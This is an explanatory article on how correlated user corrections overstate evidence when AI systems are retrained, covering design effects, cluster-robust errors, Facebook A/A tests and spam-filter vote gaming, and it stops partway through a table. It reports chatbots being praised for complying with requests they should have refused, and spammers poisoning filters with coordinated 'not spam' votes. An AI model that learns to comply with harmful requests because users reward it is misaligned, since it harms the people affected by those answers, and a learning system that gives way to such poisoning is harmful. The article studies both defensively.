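# Correlated feedback and overcounted evidence when deployed AI systems learn from user corrections

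## How much independent evidence a set of corrections contains

After releasing an AI system such as a chat assistant, a code editor or a spam filter, developers often collect users' reactions and train the next version on them. A correction here means any signal from a user that an output was wrong or should have been different, such as a thumbs-down, an edit, a rejected suggestion or a written complaint. Large services gather enormous numbers of corrections, but how strongly these support changing the system depends on how they came about. A thousand corrections from one annoyed person, or from a thousand people who copied the first complaint they saw, give the developer much less evidence than a thousand independent corrections would.

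Statisticians encountered this problem in field experiments and household surveys long before chatbots, and their methods for measuring it apply here with little change.

### From a correction to a changed model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a chart, gets one without axis labels and clicks thumbs-down. The service stores the request, the answer and the click, and the developer turns the click into a training label, such as 0 for thumbs-down and 1 for thumbs-up. An edit provides more information because it yields two texts, and the user evidently preferred the second. A follow-up message asking for the missing axis labels contains no rating, so a person or, more often, another model has to decide whether it expresses dissatisfaction.

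The developer then pools the labelled records from all users and trains on the pool. Preference tuning makes the model more likely to give outputs people rated well and less likely to give those they rated badly. Some developers train the model directly on the labels. Others first train a reward model to predict how people would rate an output, then adjust the main model until its outputs score well. Either way, the updated model usually goes to everyone, including people who never sent a correction. Training typically minimises an average error over the pooled records, so each record counts equally, and a user with 25 records has 25 times the influence of a user with one unless the developer corrects for this.

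Such signals are common in chat logs. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read about a hundred conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people mostly compare chatbots, and WildChat, where they mostly use one for everyday tasks. They marked every user message after the first that commented on the previous answer by praising it, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error or asking for something missing. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages and 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward contained such feedback. The LMSYS figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Praise was rare. The samples are small, but the WildChat sample has 165 messages with feedback from only 34 conversations, nearly five per conversation. Counting each message as separate evidence would overstate how much evidence there is, because someone who tells a chatbot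 five times that its code still fails has reported one fault, or perhaps two.

The signals are also noisy. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages that did. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, and a current model would presumably do better. Training on the results had mixed effects. The researchers trained two small open models with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad labels, to encourage answers that drew praise and discourage answers that drew complaints. Vicuna-7B's score barely changed on the easier of two benchmarks and fell on the harder one, from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Mistral-7B improved on the easier benchmark with both collections, but improved clearly on the harder one only with WildChat.

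A large number of labels can correct for this kind of random noise, because the errors tend to cancel out unless many labels are wrong for the same reason.

### Pseudoreplication

In ecology, pseudoreplication loosely means the mistake of treating repeated or related measurements as if they were independent replicates. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) defines it more strictly as using inferential statistics to test for a treatment effect when the experimenter has not replicated the treatment or the supposed replicates are not statistically independent.

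In one of his examples, an ecologist wants to know whether maple leaves in a lake rot faster at a depth of one metre than at ten. To save effort, the ecologist sinks eight bags of leaves at a single spot one metre down and another eight at a single spot ten metres down, waits a month, and finds a statistically significant difference. The difference between the two spots may be real, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. With only one spot at each depth, the sixteen bags can't show whether depth made the difference.

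In a second example, a field has two halves with slightly different beetle populations, 52 per square metre in one and 50 in the other. An experimenter sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then compares samples from the two halves using a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With 3 samples from each half, the false alarm rate is 6%. With 30 it is 16%, and with 300 it is 88%. More samples make the wrong conclusion more likely because the test gets better at detecting a difference that was there before the spraying. If the experimenter instead sprays many small plots chosen at random across the field, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

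The error was common. Hurlbert found it in 48 of 176 field experiments, which is 27% of the total and 48% of those that used inferential statistics. *Pseudoreplication Revisited* (Heffner, Butler and Reilly, 1996) checked the same journals for 1991 and 1992 and found 14 cases in 119 papers, or 12%, so ecologists seem to have heeded the warning. Other fields did worse. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (2018) surveyed studies that treated pregnant animals and then measured their offspring. It found genuine replication in 22%, pseudoreplication in 46%, and too little information to tell in the rest.

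Hurlbert's remedy is to average the samples from each experimental unit and analyse one value per unit. Extra samples make that value more precise, but they do not add units. For corrections, the corresponding idea is the unit of evidence, the smallest source whose signals can count as independent of the others for the question at hand. This is often a user or an organisation, and rarely a click. *Pseudoreplication* (2026), a chapter of an online statistics course, tests for independence by asking whether knowing one response tells you anything about another. Two clicks by the same person usually fail this test.

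Hurlbert was writing about significance tests, which a training run may not include. But a developer makes the same mistake whenever they use the number of records to determine how much to change the model.

### The design effect

Using one value per user is safe but discards information, because a person's second correction usually adds something to the first. How much it adds depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. A cluster is a group of observations that resemble one another because they share a source or cause. Here ρ ranges from 0, when a user's corrections are no more alike than those of strangers, to 1, when they are identical.

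The cost of clustering follows from the variance of an average. Take m corrections from one user, each with variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the ordered pairs. There are m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair has covariance ρσ², so

Var(sum) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ².

An average is the sum divided by m, which divides the variance by m²:

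Var(average) = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the corrections were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The bracket is therefore the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, which statisticians call the design effect. Kish et al. (1975) derive it the same way in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*. Averaging over many such users, independent of one another and with m corrections each, reduces the variance but doesn't change the bracket. Dividing the total number of corrections n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, n_eff, which is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average.

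Now take 10,000 corrections from 400 users, 25 each, and suppose ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the effective sample size is about 2,940. If half of the corrections concern tone, a naive 95% interval around that 50% would reach one percentage point either way. The honest one reaches about 1.8. The value of ρ is an assumption, and a good deal hangs on it:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
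|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.24 | 8,065 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 2,941 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 769 |
| 1 | 25 | 400 |

At ρ = 1 the effective sample size equals the number of users. At lower values, too, the number of users matters far more than the number of corrections each one sends. If the same 400 users sent ten times as many corrections, 100,000 in all, the effective sample size at ρ = 0.1 would rise from 2,941 to 3,861. Ten times as many users with 25 corrections each would raise it to about 29,400.

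Real users usually send unequal numbers of corrections, which reduces the effective sample size further. Suppose 40 enthusiasts send 160 corrections each and the other 360 users send 10 each. The total is still 10,000 and the mean is still 25 per user, but most corrections now come from the enthusiasts. The m in the formula must therefore be the average cluster size weighted by cluster size, which is 106 here. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect becomes 11.5 and the effective sample size drops to 870. Averaging each user's corrections first, and then averaging across users, raises it to about 2,200. The result then describes the average user rather than the average correction, and the two can differ if enthusiasts want different things from other users.

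A developer can estimate ρ from the logs as the share of the total variance that lies between users, but the estimate applies only to the question it was calculated for. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter in a United Nations handbook on household surveys, warn against applying one survey's design effect to another and note that design effects differ between estimates within a single survey. In correction logs, for example, a person's complaints about tone may be nearly identical while their complaints about arithmetic have little in common.

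Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to sets of test prompts that AI developers write from a limited number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is again 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts. Kaur also shows how easily readers can lose track of the unit being counted. The model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, even though users receive individual responses. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. Much the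 same applies to a user who argues with a chatbot through a long conversation.

### Unequal weights

Developers may also count some people's corrections more heavily than others', for instance because those people have been reliable before. This has a cost even when all the signals are independent. If signal i has weight wᵢ and every signal has variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², so

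n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw².

The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Kalton and colleagues apply it to a country where one region holds 80% of the people and another holds 20%, and a survey takes 1,000 interviews in each. A correct national average has to give the first region's interviews four times the weight, which makes it about as precise as an average from 1,471 equally weighted interviews, rather than 2,000. The same formula applies to corrections. If 100 trusted users out of 1,000 get a weight of 10 and the rest get a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 331 users.

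That figure may be too pessimistic because it depends on every signal being equally noisy. If the trusted users really are more accurate, giving them more weight can improve precision. The formula is more useful for showing the effect of weights that nobody chose. A user who sends m identical corrections effectively has a weight of m. If each of the 40 enthusiasts and 360 others above only repeated a single correction, their 10,000 corrections would provide as much evidence as 94 independent ones.

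### The most that one cluster can be worth

Within a single cluster, more signals eventually stop helping. With n signals that all have correlation ρ with one another, the effective sample size is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero and the whole expression approaches 1/ρ from below. At ρ = 0.1, the limit is therefore ten independent signals. Ten correlated signals are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9.

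Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how correlated errors limit what a decision maker can learn from several sources. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on its precision "tend to be remarkably low". The value of consulting one more source can also fall quickly, which matters to anyone paying for ratings.

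Even a tiny correlation matters if the effect is small and the cluster is large. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many human votes it takes to tell which of two AI models people prefer. If people choose the better one 55% of the time, 1,051 independent votes give a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Lee then treated all the votes as one cluster. At ρ = 0.0001, the requirement rises to 1,174. At ρ = 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because they can never be worth more than 1/ρ = 1,000 independent votes and the test requires 1,051. Correlation matters much less when the difference is large. For the median pair of models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, 26 votes are enough if they are independent and 34 are enough at ρ = 0.01.

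Lee meant the single cluster as a pessimistic case. In the real Arena votes, allowing for any correlation among votes on the same prompt left the standard errors practically unchanged. That is reassuring about prompts, but hardly anyone on the Arena reuses a prompt, so few votes could be grouped this way. The result doesn't show how similar one visitor's votes are to each other, or what the visitors have in common.

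### The same error in odds

In Bayesian terms, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim, so counting copies as independent can greatly inflate those odds. Suppose users flag a faulty answer with probability 0.7 and a sound one with probability 0.3. One flag then multiplies the odds that the answer is faulty by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Ten independent flags multiply them by (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. If nine of the ten are copies of the first, they were certain to follow it whether or not the answer was faulty, so all ten together still multiply the odds by only about 2.3.

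If one answer in a hundred is faulty, an answer that receives ten independent flags has a 98% probability of being faulty, while an answer that receives one flag and nine copies of it has a probability of a little over 2%. A developer who cannot distinguish these cases does not know whether to retrain the model.

Most real cases lie in between. With ten flags and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 5.3, and raising 2.3 to that power gives a factor of roughly 86. The design effect describes the variance of an average, and Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into a likelihood is a first approximation. A proper calculation needs a model of how the signals came to be related.

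### Too much confidence, or the wrong answer

The problem so far has been an average that may be about right but looks more certain than it is. Counting the evidence properly and finding more independent sources fixes this, but more sources do not help if the average is biased. For example, if every rater prefers a confident tone to a correct answer, ratings from a million independent people will give a very precise estimate of that preference, and a model trained on them will learn to sound confident.

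In chat logs, Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind positive feedback were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. When they read these requests, they saw that users tended to praise the model for complying with requests it should have refused. The praise was sincere, but training on it would encourage the model to keep complying. Those users may well have acted independently, so calculating an effective sample size would not reveal this problem.

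The two failures occur together when all the raters belong to one cluster. The error they share is then what makes them correlated, and the 1/ρ ceiling applies to the whole data set. Nobody can estimate ρ from a single cluster, because estimating it requires comparing clusters. The developer sees many people agreeing, as they would if they were all correct. Detecting the error requires another kind of measurement, such as checking the answers against known facts.

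### Where the dependence comes from

The most obvious source of dependence is one person giving feedback repeatedly, such as by voting many times or complaining five times in one conversation. These signals cluster by user, and the log normally records which user gave them. Signals can also cluster by item, when many people react to the same answer. A calculation that adjusts only for repeated users will then understate the dependence.

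Coordinated signals are harder to spot because they look as though they came from strangers, whether a group sends them or one person with many accounts. They belong in one cluster per organiser, but the log doesn't record who that is. Counting one vote per account gives no protection, and it may even reward the organiser for opening more accounts.

When people can see earlier verdicts, some copy them without anyone organising it, and others copy those people in turn. The result is a cascade, a sequence in which later people add little information of their own. A single value of ρ describes a cascade badly because the order of the votes matters. The first few may be quite independent, while the thousandth is almost entirely copied.

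Raters can share a bias without any contact with each other. For example, they may all favour longer answers, or answers that match their own views. Separating their accounts or hiding the vote count does not remove this bias.

The last source is the system itself. In online learning, a developer repeatedly updates the system on data from its own deployment, so each batch of corrections responds to a model that earlier batches shaped. If a handful of complaints on Monday makes an assistant more cautious, users on Tuesday react to cautious answers, and the bolder answers they might have preferred no longer appear in the log. Ecologists know a milder version of this problem, which Heffner and colleagues describe as temporal pseudoreplication, in which someone samples one unit repeatedly and counts each sample as a new unit. Thirty nightly batches from one system are likewise a single connected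 history, and the later batches may agree with the earlier ones because of the earlier updates.

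## Facebook's tests with no real difference: repeated users and repeated items

Suppose an advertising experiment records one million impressions (occasions on which an ad appeared on someone's screen) involving only 10,000 users and 1,000 ads. Bakshy and Eckles (2013) use this example in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* to explain why very large online experiments can still give uncertain results. Some users click on ads far more often than others, and some ads attract far more clicks, so two impressions that share a user or an ad tend to have similar outcomes.

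The design effect deals with one kind of cluster at a time, whereas each impression here belongs to both a user and an ad. A common model simply adds up the separate influences. The outcome when user i sees ad j is

Y = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + ε,

where μ is the overall average, αᵢ is the user's tendency to click more or less than average, βⱼ is the same for the ad, and ε is everything else. The average of N such outcomes has variance

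(1/N) × (ν_A σ²_α + ν_B σ²_β + σ²_ε).

Here ν_A is the number of observations that share a user with a typical observation, counting itself, and ν_B is the same count for ads. If every user saw 100 ads and every ad appeared 1,000 times, ν_A would be 100 and ν_B would be 1,000. Suppose that differences between users account for 1% of the variance in clicks, and differences between ads for another 1%. The bracket is then 1 + 10 + 0.98, or about 12, compared with 1 for independent impressions, so the million impressions provide as much information as about 83,000 independent ones.

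### Testing for a difference that isn't there

Companies usually try out a change with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with users who have the old one. In an A/A test both groups get the same version, so every statistically significant difference is a false positive. At the usual 5% significance level, a sound method should find such a difference in about 5% of A/A tests. A higher rate means the method is counting more evidence than the data contain. Researchers can run this check without estimating ρ or knowing why the observations are related.

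Bakshy and Eckles, who both worked at Facebook, ran A/A tests on the site's records of clicks on ads, search results and News Feed stories. A random 1% of users gave roughly these figures:

| | Ads | Search | News Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4.5 million | 908,000 | 545,000 |
| Items | 317,000 | 1.4 million | 327,000 |
| Distinct user–item pairs | 24.1 million | 4.3 million | 2.9 million |
| Observations sharing a user (ν_A) | 18.5 | 35.5 | 20.3 |
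| Observations sharing an item (ν_B) | 6,626 | 544 | 1,333 |

The researchers randomly sorted users into 100 groups and compared click rates between 50 pairs of groups. They did this ten times, with a new random sorting each time, for a total of 500 comparisons. For each comparison, they calculated a 95% confidence interval with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if someone collected the data again. They gave the existing observations random weights, recalculated the result, and repeated this 500 times. The spread of the recalculated results serves as the standard error.

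What matters is which observations share a weight. Bakshy and Eckles compared four versions:

| What gets a random weight | False positives in the A/A tests |
|---|---|
| Each observation separately | Far above 5%, and nearly 50% for search after two weeks |
| Each item | Often above 5% |
| Each user | About 5% |
| Each user and each item, multiplied together | Below 5% |

A false-positive rate of 50% implies that the true standard error was about 2.9 times the calculated one, so the design effect was about 8. With 35.5 observations from a typical user, that corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.2 if repeated users account for the whole design effect.

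The chance of at least one such error grows with the number of comparisons a company makes. The average experiment on one of Facebook's testing platforms compared 3.7 new versions. With four independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 18.5% if the method has the advertised 5% error rate, and 59% if the true rate is 20%.

Weighting users alone worked well, even though the typical ad impression shared its ad with thousands of others, because the tests compared two groups who saw much the same ads. A popular ad raises the click rate in both groups, so most of its effect disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other. The effects of individual users don't cancel this way because each user is in only one group.

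The cancellation can fail once the two groups get different treatment. Bakshy and Eckles simulated experiments in which a change made some ads more attractive and others less, with no effect on average. When differences between ads were moderately large and an ad's appeal under the old version had a correlation of 0.75 with its appeal under the new one, the user bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value only 87.5% of the time, a false-positive rate of 12.5%. A method that does well in an A/A test may therefore still fail in an A/B test. Weighting users and ads together gave slightly conservative intervals throughout. Bakshy and Eckles also simulated experiments that showed the two groups different items, but later withdrew those results because of a software error.

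### Reweighting users and prompts together

The version that weights both users and items is a multiway bootstrap. It is easy to follow on a small table of ratings, where 1 is a thumbs-down, 0 is a thumbs-up and a dash means no rating:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | – |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | – | 0 | 0 |

Three of the seven ratings are negative, or 43%. To see how uncertain that figure is:

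1. Draw a random weight for each user from a distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. Suppose Ana gets 2, Ben 1 and Cleo 0.
2. Draw a weight for each prompt in the same way. Suppose they get 3, 1 and 0.
3. Multiply. Ana's rating of prompt 1 has weight 2 × 3 = 6 and her rating of prompt 2 has weight 2. Ben's ratings have weights 3, 1 and 0, and Cleo's have weight 0.
4. Recalculate the average. The weights add up to 12 and the negative ratings make up 11 of that, so the share is now 92%.
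5. Start again with new weights. If the users get 0, 1 and 2 and the prompts get 1, 0 and 2, the share is one in seven, or 14%.

After several hundred rounds, the standard deviation of the recalculated shares is the standard error. Three users and three prompts are too few for a useful standard error, but the large changes between rounds show how much the 43% depends on Ana and on prompt 1. Weighting each of the seven ratings separately would hide this, because Ana's two ratings would rarely drop out together.

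The method suits large services because a program can generate each user's weights from the user's ID as the data arrive. It isn't exact, and *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007), about a method that resamples whole rows and columns of a table, cites a proof that no bootstrap can be exact for data of this kind. Its example is Netflix's collection of 100 million film ratings, where a typical rating shares its customer with about 646 ratings and its film with about 56,200. If differences between films account for only 1% of the variance, the 100 million ratings give an estimate of the average about as precise as 180,000 independent ratings would.

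Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, showed that with two kinds of cluster, the multiway bootstrap overstates the variance by a factor of three at most, which makes intervals up to about 1.7 times too wide. A bootstrap of single ratings could understate the variance by a factor of up to 56,200 on the Netflix data. Small effects can remain statistically significant under the more cautious method, even after allowing for repeated commenters, sharers and links. This was true of two differences on Facebook, where British users wrote slightly longer comments than Americans on mobile devices and slightly shorter ones on the standard website.

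### Cluster-robust standard errors

Economists more often use a formula. They subtract the overall average from every rating, add up the differences for each user, square each user's total, add the squares, divide by the square of the number of ratings and take the square root. If a user's ratings are all above or all below the average, that user's total is large, which raises the standard error. If a user's ratings are unrelated, the differences mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the method for tests in which a language model answers several questions about one passage, and describes it as a "sliding scale" between these cases.

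On the small table, the ordinary standard error is 0.19 and the one clustered by user is 0.21. Clustering by both user and prompt gives 0.23. Its variance is the sum of the variances clustered by user and by prompt, minus the ordinary variance, which would otherwise be counted twice. This method doesn't require estimating ρ or assuming that it is the same for every user. It assumes only that ratings are independent if they share neither a user nor a prompt.

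The method also needs enough clusters, because it uses the clusters themselves to estimate how much clusters vary. If ten thousand corrections come from five organisations, that estimate is based on only five totals. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, reject the common advice that 50 clusters are enough. They write that 20 can be enough in favourable conditions, while 200 may not be in unfavourable ones.

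Tests are least reliable when clusters are very unequal in size. MacKinnon and colleagues describe simulations in which one cluster held half the data, and tests at the 5% level gave false positives almost 50% of the time, even with 201 clusters. Researchers who study American company law face this problem because about half of all US incorporations are in Delaware. A developer could have a similar problem if one large customer sends most of the corrections. Tests also fail when very few clusters receive the treatment. If a developer tries a new model at only one organisation, the standard error can be too small by a factor of five or more, however many other organisations keep the old model.

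One remedy is to recalculate the result with each cluster left out in turn and base the standard error on how much it changes. This tends to be more reliable than the usual formula and also shows whether the result depends on a single customer. MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which creates artificial data by randomly reversing the signs of the errors in whole clusters. For small tests of language models, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard formulas, including the clustered one, and proposes a Bayesian model of the clusters.

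Analysts also have to decide how large a cluster is. If colleagues at one company share habits and instructions, clustering by user is too fine and produces false positives. Clustering by company avoids this but leaves fewer clusters, and the confidence intervals may be wider than necessary.

### Assigned by user, measured by purchase

Many companies run A/B tests that assign users to groups and then measure something each user does repeatedly. In *Analysing e-Commerce A/B Tests with Dependent Data*, Liu and McCoy (2022) examined how this affects results at the online fashion retailer ASOS. Their data covered about 4 million users, who bought about 33 million items in 10 million transactions over two months. They calculated standard errors first by treating transactions or items as independent, and then by using a bootstrap that weighted whole users.

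Over 30 days, the bootstrap's standard error was 1.40 times the ordinary one for the average value of a basket, 1.95 times for the number of items in it, and 3.70 times for the average price of an item. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects. The design effect for price is almost 14, so 14 items sold gave about as much information as one independent observation. Customers tend to keep buying at similar prices, and one basket can hold several items.

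Liu and McCoy also calculated that if the true standard error is twice the reported one, a 95% interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time. An experiment designed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect would actually have about a 29% chance.

Running a test for longer may not make its estimate more precise. When Liu and McCoy extended the period, the standard error sometimes stopped falling and even rose, probably because returning customers were adding observations to existing clusters. In the Facebook data, the number of observations per user also grew steadily over time. A code editor such as Cursor would have the same problem if it gave some users a new model and counted every rejected suggestion as a separate result.

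### Corrections from recurring users and prompts

Corrections have the same structure as the Facebook clicks, with prompts in place of ads. The earlier example of 10,000 corrections from 400 users had an effective sample size of 2,941 at ρ = 0.1. Suppose these corrections also cover only 100 prompts, with 100 corrections each, and differences between prompts account for another 10% of the variance. The variance of the mean is then 25 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 13.3 times as large as for independent corrections, and the effective sample size falls to about 750. Recruiting more users to rate the same 100 prompts could never raise it above 1,000.

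How often prompts recur depends on the service. Prompts hardly ever recurred in Lee's Chatbot Arena votes, but many services offer suggested prompts, and many raters see the same questions when a test set is used. Differently worded requests can also expose the same fault, so grouping only identical texts will miss some of the dependence.

Facebook's finding that clustering by user is usually sufficient applies to comparisons between two groups. A developer reading a correction log often has only one group. If the developer is measuring what share of answers are too long, a few prompts that invite long answers will raise that share, and there is no second group to cancel out their effect. Prompts therefore deserve more attention in a correction log than items did in Facebook's A/A tests.

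A developer can run A/A tests on an existing log by repeatedly splitting one model's users into random halves and comparing their complaint rates. If far more than 5% of the comparisons are significant, the method overcounts evidence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters instead of single observations, for example when a model has answered the same question several times.

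Such a test can still miss anything that affects both halves equally. Suppose one person controls a thousand accounts that all send the same complaint. A random split puts about 500 in each half, so the two halves show similar complaint rates even though the overall rate may be badly wrong. A bias that all users share also cancels out when the halves are compared.

### When adjusting for clusters is a mistake

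Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue against adjusting for every possible cluster as a precaution. In their view, the need to adjust depends on how people got into the sample and how they got their treatment, and similarity within groups is not enough to justify it. If an experimenter picks individuals at random from the whole population and assigns each one to a treatment at random, the standard errors should not be clustered by state or age group, even if people in the same group are very much alike.

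Their 2017 draft illustrates this with an artificial population of 10 million people in 100 equal groups. A treatment raises the outcome by one in half of the groups and lowers it by one in the other half, so its average effect is zero. They sampled 1% of the people at random, randomly treated about half of them, and repeated this 10,000 times. The ordinary standard error averaged 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained zero 95% of the time. The clustered standard error averaged 0.051, and its intervals contained zero every time because they were about seven times too wide.

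Both standard errors can be correct, depending on what the analyst wants to know. The ordinary one measures uncertainty about these 100 groups. The clustered one would be right if the 100 groups were a random sample from a much larger number, since another sample might have included more groups that benefit. The data look the same either way, so the analyst has to know where the sample came from.

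Real data often fall in between. Abadie and colleagues estimated the relation between college attendance and earnings for 2.6 million people in the 2000 US census, treating the 50 states, Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico as 52 clusters. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012 and the clustered one was 0.0269. The ordinary error was too small because college attendance differs between states, and the clustered error was too large because the data already included every state. A corrected formula gave 0.0035. In simulations based on these data, 95% intervals contained the true value 47% of the time with the ordinary formula, 100% with the clustered formula, and 97% with the corrected formula.

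This conflicts with a rule of thumb that MacKinnon and colleagues discuss, which is to cluster at whatever level gives the largest standard error. The rule protects against false positives, but a developer who follows it may dismiss real faults for lack of evidence. MacKinnon and colleagues treat the data as one outcome of a random process, whereas Abadie and colleagues start from a fixed population. The two approaches agree that the analysis of an ordinary A/B test should cluster by user if assignment is by user. The corrected formula offers no improvement there, because it needs both treated and untreated observations within each cluster.

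A developer who only cares how a model performs on a fixed list of 100 prompts can leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but one who expects new prompts needs to include it. In Bakshy and Eckles's simulations with effects on particular ads, the effects averaged zero over all the ads that might have been drawn, but not over the 199 that appeared. The user bootstrap failed because the question was about ads in general.

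The same reasoning supports clustering corrections by user in most training. The users in the log are a non-random sample of the larger population that will use the updated model. Clustering by country is harder to justify if the service already has users in every country of interest and drew its records at random from all of them.

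## Spam filters and organised "not spam" votes

Splitting users at random cannot reveal that one person controls a thousand accounts. Web mail services, which were among the first large systems to learn from user corrections, met this problem early. Their users can click "Report spam" on an unwanted message in the inbox, or "Not spam" on a wanted message in the spam folder. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe in *The War Against Spam* how Gmail used both clicks. Gmail combined labels from users and an automatic classifier to track how much spam and how much wanted mail came from each source, such as a domain or an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet). It used these statistics to give each source a reputation score, and immediately labelled mail from sources with very low scores as spam. The clicks also helped to train the rules that Gmail applied to the messages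 themselves.

A "not spam" click therefore moved one message out of the spam folder, improved the sender's reputation for all users, and taught the filter that similar messages were wanted. Microsoft's *A bit more on the spam chief interview* quotes Yahoo's antispam chief, Mark Risher, calling the click "a powerful signal to our systems that we've made a mistake".

"Not spam" votes were also scarce. Taylor and colleagues noted that many users hardly ever looked in their spam folders. Those who looked and found only spam had no reason to click anything, so honest users rarely left a record contradicting a false "not spam" vote. If a message lands in 100,000 spam folders and the spammer controls 300 of those accounts, those 300 may cast the only votes on that sender.

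### Votes from hacked accounts

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found spammers voting "not spam" on their own messages. The researchers called this a vote gaming attack. The spammers used bots, programs running on hijacked computers, to control large collections of hacked email accounts, which received the spam and voted on it. The filter then treated the spam as legitimate mail, so the IP addresses that sent it could keep sending for longer.

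A provider that checks accounts one at a time has little chance of noticing organised "not spam" votes. A hacked account belongs to a real person and has an ordinary history, and it only needs to cast a few votes if there are enough others like it. It doesn't need to send spam, so it can escape systems that look for accounts that do. One such system, *BotGraph* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009), searched for groups. It built large networks of users and looked for tightly connected parts to find accounts that bots were using to send spam.

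Ramachandran and colleagues instead developed a method for clustering the voters. It flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%, and they judged it nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods for finding accounts that send spam.

A false-positive rate usually means the share of honest accounts that a method wrongly flags. At 0.17%, a service with ten million honest voters would wrongly flag 17,000 of them. Locking their accounts would be a serious problem, but most of them would never notice if the service only stopped counting their votes towards other people's filters.

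### How shared votes reveal a group

The method works because accounts under common control serve the same purpose. Ramachandran (2011) points out in *Mitigating spam using network-level features* that a bot cannot act independently of the other bots in its network. A spammer needs "not spam" votes for particular senders, so the spammer's accounts repeatedly vote for those senders, while honest users vote for mail from many different senders.

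A simplified example shows how strong this signal can be. Suppose 100,000 senders receive "not spam" votes in a month, and each honest account votes for five of them at random. A million honest accounts form about 500 billion pairs, but the expected number of pairs with three or more senders in common is only 0.3. A spammer then adds 1,000 accounts, each voting for five of the spammer's 20 sending addresses. Any two of these accounts have about a 7% chance of sharing at least three senders, so a typical one is linked to about 73 others. Because each account casts five votes, as an honest one does, only a comparison between accounts reveals them.

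Once the provider has found the group of linked accounts, it can count them as one source. If 200 honest users report a sender as spam and 1,000 linked accounts vote "not spam", 83% of the votes are "not spam". Merging the linked accounts into a single vote reduces that share to 0.5%.

The method is harder to apply to real votes because they are not random. Thousands of strangers may rescue mail from the same airline and the same bank, so sharing a popular sender should count for much less than sharing an obscure one. Fifty choir members who all rescue the choir's newsletter and its ticket seller's emails might look like a small botnet, and merging them would discard the views of fifty real people. A spammer can also avoid having its accounts linked by using each one to vote only once. This reduces the total in the example from 5,000 votes to 1,000, but the provider would then have to find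 the group some other way, such as by the timing of the votes or the machines they came from.

### Caps and decaying weights

The attacks continued after 2011. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not say how many accounts took part or whether any attempt succeeded.

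Bursztein's first recommendation was to prevent a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. A developer can cap the number of examples per user, or give a user's repeated reports less and less weight. Bursztein gave no formula for the weights, but a simple choice is to give a user's kth report a weight of 1/k. The first report then counts as 1, the second as 1/2 and the third as 1/3. The total for n reports is

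1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58,

which grows very slowly. Here is what each rule does, with a cap of 10 as an example:

| Source of the reports | No limit | Cap of 10 per user | Weight of 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 10 reports | 10 | 10 | 2.9 |
| One user, 100 reports | 100 | 10 | 5.2 |
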